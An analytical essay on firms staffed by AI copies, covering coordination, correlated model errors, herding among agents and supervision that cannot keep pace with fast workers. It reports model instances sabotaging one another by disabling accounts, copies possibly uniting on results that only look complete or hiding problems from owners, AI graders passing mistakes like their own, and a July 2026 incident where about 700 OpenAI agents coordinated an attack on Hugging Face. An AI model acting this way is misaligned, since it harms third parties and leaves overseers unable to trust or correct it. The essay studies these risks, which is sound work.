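In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a firm whose workers and managers are all AI systems. He assumes these systems can do basically anything a person can. Even with that assumption, he is only 25% sure his description is roughly right.

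Patel's firm could run a million copies of an AI equivalent of Google's best engineers, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and give each copy a different project. An example from Imas and colleagues shows why copying a team may be better than copying a single star worker. In it, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Their formula gives a firm made only of coders a competence of 1.8, however many it has, because weak writing lowers the quality of the whole product. A firm with equal numbers of each scores 5.

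Patel also suggests replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would send out specialized copies and learn from them through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It would absorb the context of the whole firm, whereas a human chief executive sees filtered reports. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year to run this model.

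If this worked, it would remove much of the control loss that Williamson described, because managers at every level would start with the leader's intentions. But the AI systems that Ding, Lan and their colleagues studied use copying without merging, because their workers pass on what they learn only through written reports. Patel wonders in a footnote whether firms would want to keep this bottleneck, since having to compress information can turn it into insight.

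Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's because their members will coordinate so cheaply. Imas and colleagues' example helps to separate that claim from the claim that copies will be skilled. In a firm with *m* members, output per member is

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

Here L is the members' competence, φ measures the gain from dividing the work, and y measures how well members build on one another's work. As the firm grows, the gain from dividing the work levels off. If y is below 1, the last factor keeps shrinking, so output per member eventually falls. It is highest when φ/(1+m)² = (1−y)/(1+m), which gives

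m = φ/(1−y) − 1

With φ set at 1.75, as in their example, the best size depends on coordination as follows.

| Coordination, y | Best number of members |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 16 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence, so replacing every member with a copy of a star would raise output without making a larger firm more efficient. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, so the exact sizes mean little. But it shows that Patel's giant firm needs copies that are not only cheap and able but also much better than people at coordinating.

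### How local knowledge moves to the centre

Patel's central model also needs the knowledge that people on the spot have. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all this knowledge, because much of it is local, changes quickly or is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes such knowledge easier to gather and lets one decision-maker process more information.

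One model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what her neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify this effort, so it depends on what she expects to gain when she and headquarters later bargain over the income. If she owns the café, she can still earn something from her knowledge even when the bargaining fails.

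Let v be the value that a little more effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and uses one café. If headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them, the effort is worth λ times as much. If she owns her café and works alone, she can still get a share α of v. The model's bargaining rule gives her an incentive of λv/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership, leaving out a term that is the same in both. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

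λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes her effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. It can also be better below that threshold, because headquarters' own efforts matter too.

If the manager's knowledge cannot be separated from her, however, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café without her, so local ownership is always better in this model. AI lets headquarters record local knowledge as data or build it into an AI model, and so own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it.

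Headquarters must also be able to process the information it receives. If it can process information about only K of N cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). With ten cafés and α at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than about 6.2 if headquarters can process information about two cafés, but by more than about 1.24 if it can do so for all ten.

The cookie chain Mrs. Fields centralized decisions in this way in the 1980s. Its headquarters used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This increase is only indirect evidence about AI, because most of it came before current models, and because a few firms can dominate a market while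 leaving many decisions to local managers.

They expect some decisions to stay local, for example where rare situations leave little data, messages take too long to arrive, or the law requires a human. But they warn that central control could reduce human workers' bargaining power and give them less reason to learn new skills.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, local ownership helps because it motivates managers. If training can motivate AI workers instead, an organization made only of AI has less reason to give them local control. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that even AI agents may need authority to act in situations nobody foresaw.

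### Whether copies would have the problems of a bureaucracy

Wentworth's doubts about HCH, the imagined tree of copies that answer one another's questions, rest largely on experience with human organizations. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that this experience might not apply to copies. Human employees have different interests, even if most of them consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so an organization can afford only a limited number of coordinators. Copies of one person would share her values, and an organization could cheaply add more of them to coordinate the rest.

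Dai pointed out that economic theories of the firm depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist. He was also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth had not explained why copies would repeat the failures of human organizations.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah largely agreed with Dai and added that there would be less politics among identical members. He also argued that copies could use more elaborate procedures for working together. A human organization has to teach such a procedure to every member, so the work of teaching grows with its size. Developers could teach it to one model, and every copy would know it. Wentworth accepted this argument but said that researchers who relied on it should be testing such procedures on people.

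Wentworth replied that organizations struggle to share information even when their members agree. One example is *credit assignment*, working out how much each member contributed to a result. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who seemed to share a goal and did not try to take undue credit, but they still had many coordination problems.

Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about what each could do. They then agreed that anyone could take a risk if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Everyone trusted the others to report honestly, but the price still saved hours of discussion because each person could use it to judge how much a risk would harm the rest.

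Dai accepted that prices carry information, but said that people with different interests also have a reason to distort them, which makes some good trades fail. He thought HCH might have less trouble with information that is merely laborious to gather, because it has a nearly unlimited supply of free labour.

Copying can make credit assignment easier in one way that neither of them discussed. Suppose one AI worker finds leaks and another schedules repairs, and they save the agency money only when they work together. The operator can't tell from the savings which one deserves more computing capacity, but can run the job again with more copies of one worker and compare the results, which a human manager can rarely do. With ten workers, leaving out each one in turn takes ten more runs, while testing every combination takes 1,024. This method works only if results arrive quickly, so it can't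 be used for something like forty years of pipe replacement.

Dai's suggestion of adding coordinators is also uncertain. Wentworth argued that if more coordinators would solve the problem, organizations would already spend much more of their budgets on them. Copying could remove two obstacles that he acknowledged: managers might hire too few coordinators because they do not want rivals for their influence, and very good coordinators are expensive.

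### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth thought a large tree of copies could also mislead the person at the top even if every copy meant well. Suppose a copy near the bottom ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If its argument is convincing, the copy above may pass it on, and so may the next. Messages that survive many such steps will tend to be persuasive, whether or not they are true.

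The size of the tree matters because a larger tree has more copies producing messages and more levels at which copies choose which messages to pass on. In a tree where each copy asks two subquestions, the twentieth level below the top has about a million copies. Suppose 100 of them send a false but persuasive message, and each copy above passes it on 90% of the time. On average, about 12 of those messages reach the top. A correct but dull warning that each copy passes on half the time has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting there. Even if all million copies sent the warning, only about one would reach the top on average.

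These numbers are invented, and they apply only if nobody checks the messages against anything outside the tree. Selection would be much weaker in current orchestrator systems, which usually have only a few levels. With only one level, the persuasive message passes 90% of the time and the dull one 50%, so both often reach the orchestrator.

Shah agreed that this selection could be a serious problem but saw little real-world evidence that it makes teams useless. Another participant suggested that experiments on many of the subquestions would catch false messages, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run them. He also thought copies of himself would watch for persuasive falsehoods, but he distrusted this thought because most people probably believe that an organization of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

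An experiment could help settle the dispute by giving groups of identical agents a common goal and adding more agents while keeping the computing capacity per agent the same. Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows in this way. If Dai is right, output should grow almost in proportion to the number of agents, at least once the group has enough coordinators. If Wentworth is right, each new agent should add less than the one before, even when all are honest. Researchers could then score the agents in some groups on their own part of the work, to see how much worse a group does when its members' interests differ.

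Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a smaller test that bears on Wentworth's claim. Groups of four agents running the same model had to choose between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also knew facts that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups using its other models did so in 17% to 36%.

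The agents in this test had the same goals but different facts, so the result supports Wentworth's view that members who agree can still fail to share information. Human groups often fail this way too. But Mythos 5's much higher score suggests that better models may remove much of the problem.

### Whether copies share an aim

Dai and Shah's argument depends on copies having the same goals. Two instances of a model have the same weights, but their goals also depend on their instructions and what they have read. Anthropic tested this by asking three instances of the same model to convert one program into three programming languages, without telling them about one another. The instances quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for example by disabling one another's accounts.

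Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A careful orchestrator would not give such contradictory instructions, but it might tell one worker to cut the water agency's repair costs and another to reduce complaints, which would recreate the rivalry between two human departments.

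Copies may also agree on an aim their principal does not share, such as producing results that only look complete. Shah recognized that the hope for cooperative copies depends on first training a model that is just trying to do its task, and thought that training such a model might be the hard part.

Patel claims that an automated firm would have no principal-agent problem among its members. But in a footnote he expects a worse one between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and its shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. If the managers were pursuing the wrong aim, shareholders would have more trouble finding one who would tell them, because the managers would be united.

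Copying can also change which aims become common. Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply faster, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them apart from the others. In every stable outcome, the faster-multiplying machines displace the others, and the economy produces only machines. This is a theoretical extreme, but it shows that easy copying can be dangerous if nobody can recognize what is being copied.

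Later benefits motivate the members in Cremer's account. They cannot motivate a worker that ends after one task, but such a worker also has no private career to protect. Imas and colleagues list private career concerns among the reasons large human organizations become less efficient.

Members may keep the habits that go with a career even when they no longer have one. Wentworth expects that people in HCH would still tend to hide evidence against their answers and avoid tests that might prove them wrong, because people often do this without thinking about what they will gain. A model trained to imitate people could learn the same habits.

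### Whether more copies do better

Anthropic compared two ways of organizing agents to find security flaws in software, a task that is easy to divide. In one arrangement, 45 agents cooperated, with the same instructions, a shared forum and a set of 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. In the other arrangement, each agent worked alone on a part of the code that Anthropic assigned to it.

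With the Mythos Preview model, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about one per 100,000 tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about one per 310,000. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and about half of the cooperating agents' findings were outside it. Within the core code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

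Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so an operator might do best to use both methods. The cooperating agents also built their own tools and began to specialize, which Anthropic expects to become a larger advantage in future. So far, though, the trial offers clearer evidence for letting agents choose where to look than for having them cooperate.

The agents in that trial did not have to rely on one another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together, where one agent's changes could break another's. Agents using older models often made conflicting changes and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflict by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

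Early experiments by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Imas and colleagues cite, suggest that the benefit of adding agents falls quickly. He found that output grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At that rate, 100 agents would produce only 9 to 23 times as much as one. These figures may understate the agents' economic value because they don't count the time saved by working in parallel.

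These results count against the idea that identical agents will automatically scale well, but they do not show why output lags behind. Agents might fail to share information, as Wentworth expects, or repeat one another's work.

Each copy also uses compute, so an operator has to compare running more copies with letting one think for longer. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for a group that shares a fixed number of tokens. If the total is 100,000 and each agent needs 2,000 for instructions and messages, a single agent has 98,000 left for thinking. Ten agents that talk for three rounds have 80,000 left between them, or about 2,700 for each agent in each round.

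Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require combining several facts. Given equal amounts of thinking, the single agent did as well or better unless it had trouble using everything in its context. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found an advantage for groups, but it compared them with separate attempts combined by a vote. Using the same amount of computation, agents that debated scored 1.3 percentage points higher than the vote, and agents whose answers another agent merged scored 2.7 points higher. Agents may therefore gain from exchanging answers even if one agent that thinks for longer would do better still.

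Very long jobs may favour groups more strongly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a separate agent. No single agent came close to doing this. Whether adding copies helps therefore depends on the job, and operators may be able to predict when it will. A model that Kim and colleagues built from their experiments identified the best arrangement for 87% of new tasks.

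## What changes when members are alike

If the water agency could copy its best surveyor, it could map more streets, but the copies would be less useful for checking her maps. If she tends to mistake old iron pipes for steel ones, her copies will do the same. A surveyor who trained elsewhere will make some different mistakes, so the agency can find many errors by comparing the two surveyors' maps.

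Human organizations also benefit from differences of interest. The agency's engineers may want a large replacement programme while its finance department wants a small one. This gives the finance department a reason to look for inflated estimates, and the engineers a reason to point out savings that would leave leaking pipes in the ground. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that an organization may learn more from two advocates for opposite causes than from one neutral investigator. It is hard to reward the investigator for his work, because strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision unchanged, just as if he had found nothing. An advocate gains only if he finds evidence for his own side.

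An orchestrator can imitate this rivalry by telling one worker to argue for a plan and another to argue against it. The workers will then look for different evidence. But if both are instances of the same model, neither is likely to notice a problem that the model usually overlooks.

### How many opinions a group contains

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several members tend to make on the same cases. Suppose n surveyors estimate the depth of a pipe and the agency averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance v. The errors of any two surveyors have correlation q, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average is then

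v × (1 + (n − 1)q)/n

If q is 0, this is v/n, so the average keeps improving as the agency adds surveyors. If q is above 0, the average is only as reliable as one from a smaller number of independent surveyors:

n/(1 + (n − 1)q)

| Members | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
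| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.1 |

A hundred surveyors whose errors correlate at 0.5 produce an average about as accurate as that of two independent surveyors, and adding another thousand would barely improve it. This calculation is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes.

Correlation also weakens review. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of q, both miss 0.1² + q × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 5.5% when q is 0.5. When q is 0.9, both miss 9.1%, so the reviewer catches less than a tenth of what the author missed.

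People's errors correlate too. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Human organizations therefore have an advantage here only if AI models' errors correlate more than people's do.

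### How often models make the same mistakes

Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) has the clearest measurements for copies of the same model. They gave 15 openly available models, most of them small, 529 questions that people can answer only by rough estimation. Each model answered each question about 350 times, in teams of up to 30 instances that at first could not see one another's answers.

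Averaging the answers of 30 instances typically gave an error only 1.7% smaller than that of a single instance. If the answers had been independent, with no shared bias on any question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. The instances varied a little around the model's usual answer to each question. Averaging removed that variation but left the error in the usual answer, which was often large. Psychologists have similarly found that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging guesses from different people.

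Models from different developers also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Random choice is a low standard, since people may also find the same wrong answers tempting. But the more accurate two models were, the more they agreed on wrong answers, even if different companies had built them.

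Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this gap.

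Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and cited earlier research on human forecasters.

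The table gives the error correlations from these experiments. The last column applies the formula for the number of independent members.

| Task | Members | Correlation of errors | Worth how many independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | 30 instances of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Rough estimates | 15 different models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Comparing sentences | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
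| Picking the better response | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Forecasts | 3 models from 3 developers | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Forecasts | 3 people | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

The human forecasters answered different questions, so the last two rows are only a rough comparison. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for models on the same three tests. Even this comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of the annotators made would count as the correct answer.

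Errors in an answer key can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a good model disagrees with the key on eight questions in 100, and the model is right on four of them. Any other good model will also be marked wrong on those four, so the two will seem to share mistakes.

The measured correlation also depends on how answers are scored. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the correlation between models from six laboratories on 41 questions fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after a provisional rescoring. Some pairs of models may be nearly independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while those of eight other models correlated with one another at 0.90 on average. Across the experiments, most models share some errors, but no single figure describes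 how many.

Shared errors also affect how models judge one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

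An orchestrator that grades work by copies of itself is therefore likely to accept mistakes it would have made too. This may partly explain why reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams approved harmful work.

### When members can see one another's answers

Members may share errors from the start, and if they see one another's answers, they may also begin to follow the majority. After three rounds of debate, the answers within Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams differed 93% less, but the shared error was almost unchanged. An observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the answers more after the debate without good reason.

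De Marzo and colleagues studied this pressure in groups of 50 instances of one model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as a preference for cats or dogs. At each step, the researchers showed one randomly chosen agent the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

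Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning toward the first opinion. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group supports the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 8% of the time.

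A large group with these values usually settles on the first opinion. But if more than about 72% of its members start with the second, about 94% will end up supporting it, despite the group's leaning toward the first. If h were 0.3, the group would settle on the first opinion from any starting point.

De Marzo and colleagues found that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for one Gemma model, about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a GPT model. In one run, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the 35 left. On another pair of opinions, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

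Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, asked whether a group's size matters. In their game, two agents at a time each picked one of two words and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters but could not see the rest of the group. All agents in a group used the same model. For very large groups, the researchers simulated the agents using choice probabilities measured in the model.

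Groups sometimes strengthened single agents' preferences, but they could also reverse them or create new ones. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. A Llama model on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Depending on the model and the words, a group needed between two and about 10,000 agents to always reach the same result.

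Both papers use "misalignment" to mean that a group departs from its members' own preferences. Such a departure need not conflict with human values. Neither experiment closely resembles an organization with assigned roles. The agents had no separate jobs, no orchestrator and no evidence to examine, and most of the choices had no correct answer. Flint and colleagues' game also rewarded agreement for its own sake. A worker with a brief and documents to read has reasons for its answer besides what the others chose, so it might resist the majority more often.

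The experiments are closer to cases where AI workers must agree on a convention, such as names for the parts of a program, or where reviewers read earlier reviews before writing their own. Workers that report separately cannot follow one another unless the orchestrator shows them the other reports, so the orchestrator can avoid much of the problem by collecting every worker's first answer before sharing any.

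### What organizations gain from uniformity

Organizations have also worked hard to make people more alike. In the 1590s, Dutch army commanders divided loading and firing a gun into a fixed series of movements. Jacob de Gheyn's illustrated drill manual of 1607 shows about forty positions for the musket. Soldiers who loaded in the same order finished at about the same time, so one row could fire while the others reloaded.

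Professional training does something similar for work that is hard to reduce to fixed movements. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg observed in 1979 that a surgeon and an anaesthetist hardly need to talk while they remove an appendix, because each has learned in training what to expect from the other.

Copies of a model have this kind of uniformity from the start. They have learned the same terms, so one instance can usually write a note that another will understand as intended. They should misunderstand one another less often than the employees of two merged companies do, and they may also engage in less office politics.

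Uniform members also need less testing. Suppose a model never deletes the wrong file in 1,000 realistic tests. The developer can then be 95% confident that it would do so less than about 0.3% of the time in similar conditions, and the same limit applies to every copy. The water agency would have to test each surveyor separately. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean about 300 wrong deletions in 100,000 runs. Flint and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can behave differently when it works in a group.

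When the agency wants its surveyors to measure depth differently, it has to retrain each of them, and some will return to their old habits. A developer can correct a model once and replace every copy. This works best for mistakes that follow a pattern. All 15 of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. The researchers used questions with known answers to calculate a correction that removed the models' overall bias but did not reduce their errors on particular questions.

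Uniformity also makes failures happen at the same time. Suppose each of 100 surveyors has a 1% chance each year of making a serious mistake in all her maps. If the surveyors are independent, about one of them does so in an average year, and her maps will differ from her colleagues' maps. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, every map is wrong in about one year out of 100, and no one makes such a mistake in the other 99. The average number of bad maps is the same, but when the copies fail, the agency has no good maps and can't detect the mistake by comparing them.

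Drill and professional training make people alike only in some respects. Two surgeons may follow the same procedure but have different teachers, patients and habits, so one may still notice what the other misses. Copies of a model have all had the same training, so they share the faults it produced, including those that nobody has found.

### Whether mixing models helps

An operator could try to recover some of these differences by using models from several developers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the mixture's best model.

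Votes have a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

These results favour using the best model alone, but an operator may not know which model is best for a new kind of task. In Kohli's experiments, for example, a Qwen model did best on one test and a Claude model on another. A mixture of models can limit the damage from choosing badly. It can also keep the organization running if one company withdraws its model.

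Combining strong models with weaker ones can make a group's errors more independent than combining strong models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Google models, while the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. On one test, adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a vote among the three strongest models scored 93.3%. On a second test, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed group did best.

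*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of writing and code that a Claude model had produced. Two reviews by new instances of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. When a model from another developer did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may come from the outside reviewer's skill rather than from using two different models. Song worked alone and had to discard some records of uncertain origin.

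*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reviewer's skill can matter. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed their own and each other's work. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
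| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT's programs improved slightly more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT did, though the difference was only six programs and could be due to chance. When GPT reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke thirteen. The best results came from Claude writing alone or reviewing its own work, and Claude alone cost about half as much as having it review GPT's programs. The reviewers wrote the final programs but could not run them. A weaker reviewer might do less harm if it could only raise objections, or had to show that a program failed a test.

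An operator who mixes models should choose them by how they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to do this without access to the models' inner workings. The method uses a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If the program can shorten two models' answers much more together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. The method also corrects for how often each character appears.

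Across ten tests of 38 models, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared mistakes in this way. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether teams chosen by their measure perform better.

These experiments all measure mistakes, so they reveal little about whether models from different developers would hide one another's misconduct. An operator who mixes models also loses some benefits of uniformity, because each model needs separate testing and a correction to one does not reach the others. To catch mistakes that nearly all models share, the operator needs evidence that does not come from a model. For example, a repair crew can dig a small hole in the street and see that a pipe is iron, even if every model has marked it as steel.

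## What changes when members work faster than their supervisors

A crew at a water agency might take a week to replace the pipes under one street. If an inspector visits every Friday and the crew is laying the wrong pipe, he finds out after one street. A crew that could finish a street in ten minutes and worked around the clock would lay the wrong pipe under about 1,000 streets between visits.

Human organizations rely on supervision keeping pace with work. Reviews, budgets and audits usually happen before ordinary staff can do much that can't be reversed. Employers seldom have to think about this, because people doing the same job work at broadly similar speeds. AI workers can work too fast for these checks. Even if they are honest and their reports are passed up intact, the reports may arrive too late.

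### How much a reviewer can examine

Suppose N workers each take k consequential actions an hour, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, and a reviewer can examine m actions an hour. The share that the reviewer examines is at most

m/(Nk)

If an agency has 50 workers who each take 20 actions an hour, a reviewer who can check 40 actions an hour sees 4% of the 1,000 total. The agency would need 25 such reviewers to check every action. If the workers double their speed and the reviewer doesn't get faster, one reviewer's share falls to 2%.

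A 4% sample is better at catching repeated mistakes than single ones. If a worker makes the same mistake 50 times and the reviewer picks actions at random, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. If all 50 workers are copies that make the same mistake every time, the first review will reveal it, after about 25 bad actions. But a single disastrous action has only a 4% chance of being in the sample, and even if it is, the reviewer may see it too late.

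The agency could make every worker wait for approval, but the system would take only 40 actions an hour. It could also require approval only for actions that nobody can reverse, as the Forest Service did for large timber sales. If these are fewer than 4% of all actions, one reviewer can approve each of them in advance. Something then has to sort the actions as fast as the workers take them, and any irreversible action that it sorts as reversible will go ahead without approval.

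### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in August 2012 because a trading program acted faster than its managers could respond. The program was ordinary software, not an AI model, but it worked partly like an orchestrator, dividing customers' orders into smaller ones and sending these to the markets.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the loss arose because a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers and nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the code that notified this function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused a signal that had once switched the old function on.

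| Time in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate on its risk controls |
| From 27 July | Knight installed the new code but missed one server |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error, and nobody acted on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened |
| About 45 minutes of trading | The program turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades |

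As soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Nobody had clear instructions about when to disconnect the program. While the program was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too. The firm eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

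Besides the yearly certificate, Knight's procedures required a compliance analyst to check the reviewers' work twice a year. Neither could help in an emergency that lasted 45 minutes. In that time, a person reading one trade every ten seconds would have read 270 of the 4 million trades.

But a program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have detected the fault almost at once, without anyone reading the trades, and the SEC criticized Knight for having no such control. It also found that Knight had broken an SEC rule by not linking its financial limits to anything that would stop trading automatically. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

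Speed was only part of the cause. It made an ordinary mistake ruinous before anyone understood it, but the SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. The remedy was also unusually easy, because a few totals were enough to show that something was wrong.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

AI agents can do many different things at once, so their supervisors may not know which total to watch. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately began messaging each other, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

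OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI says that an internal team observed related activity in late May, but that its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response in July.

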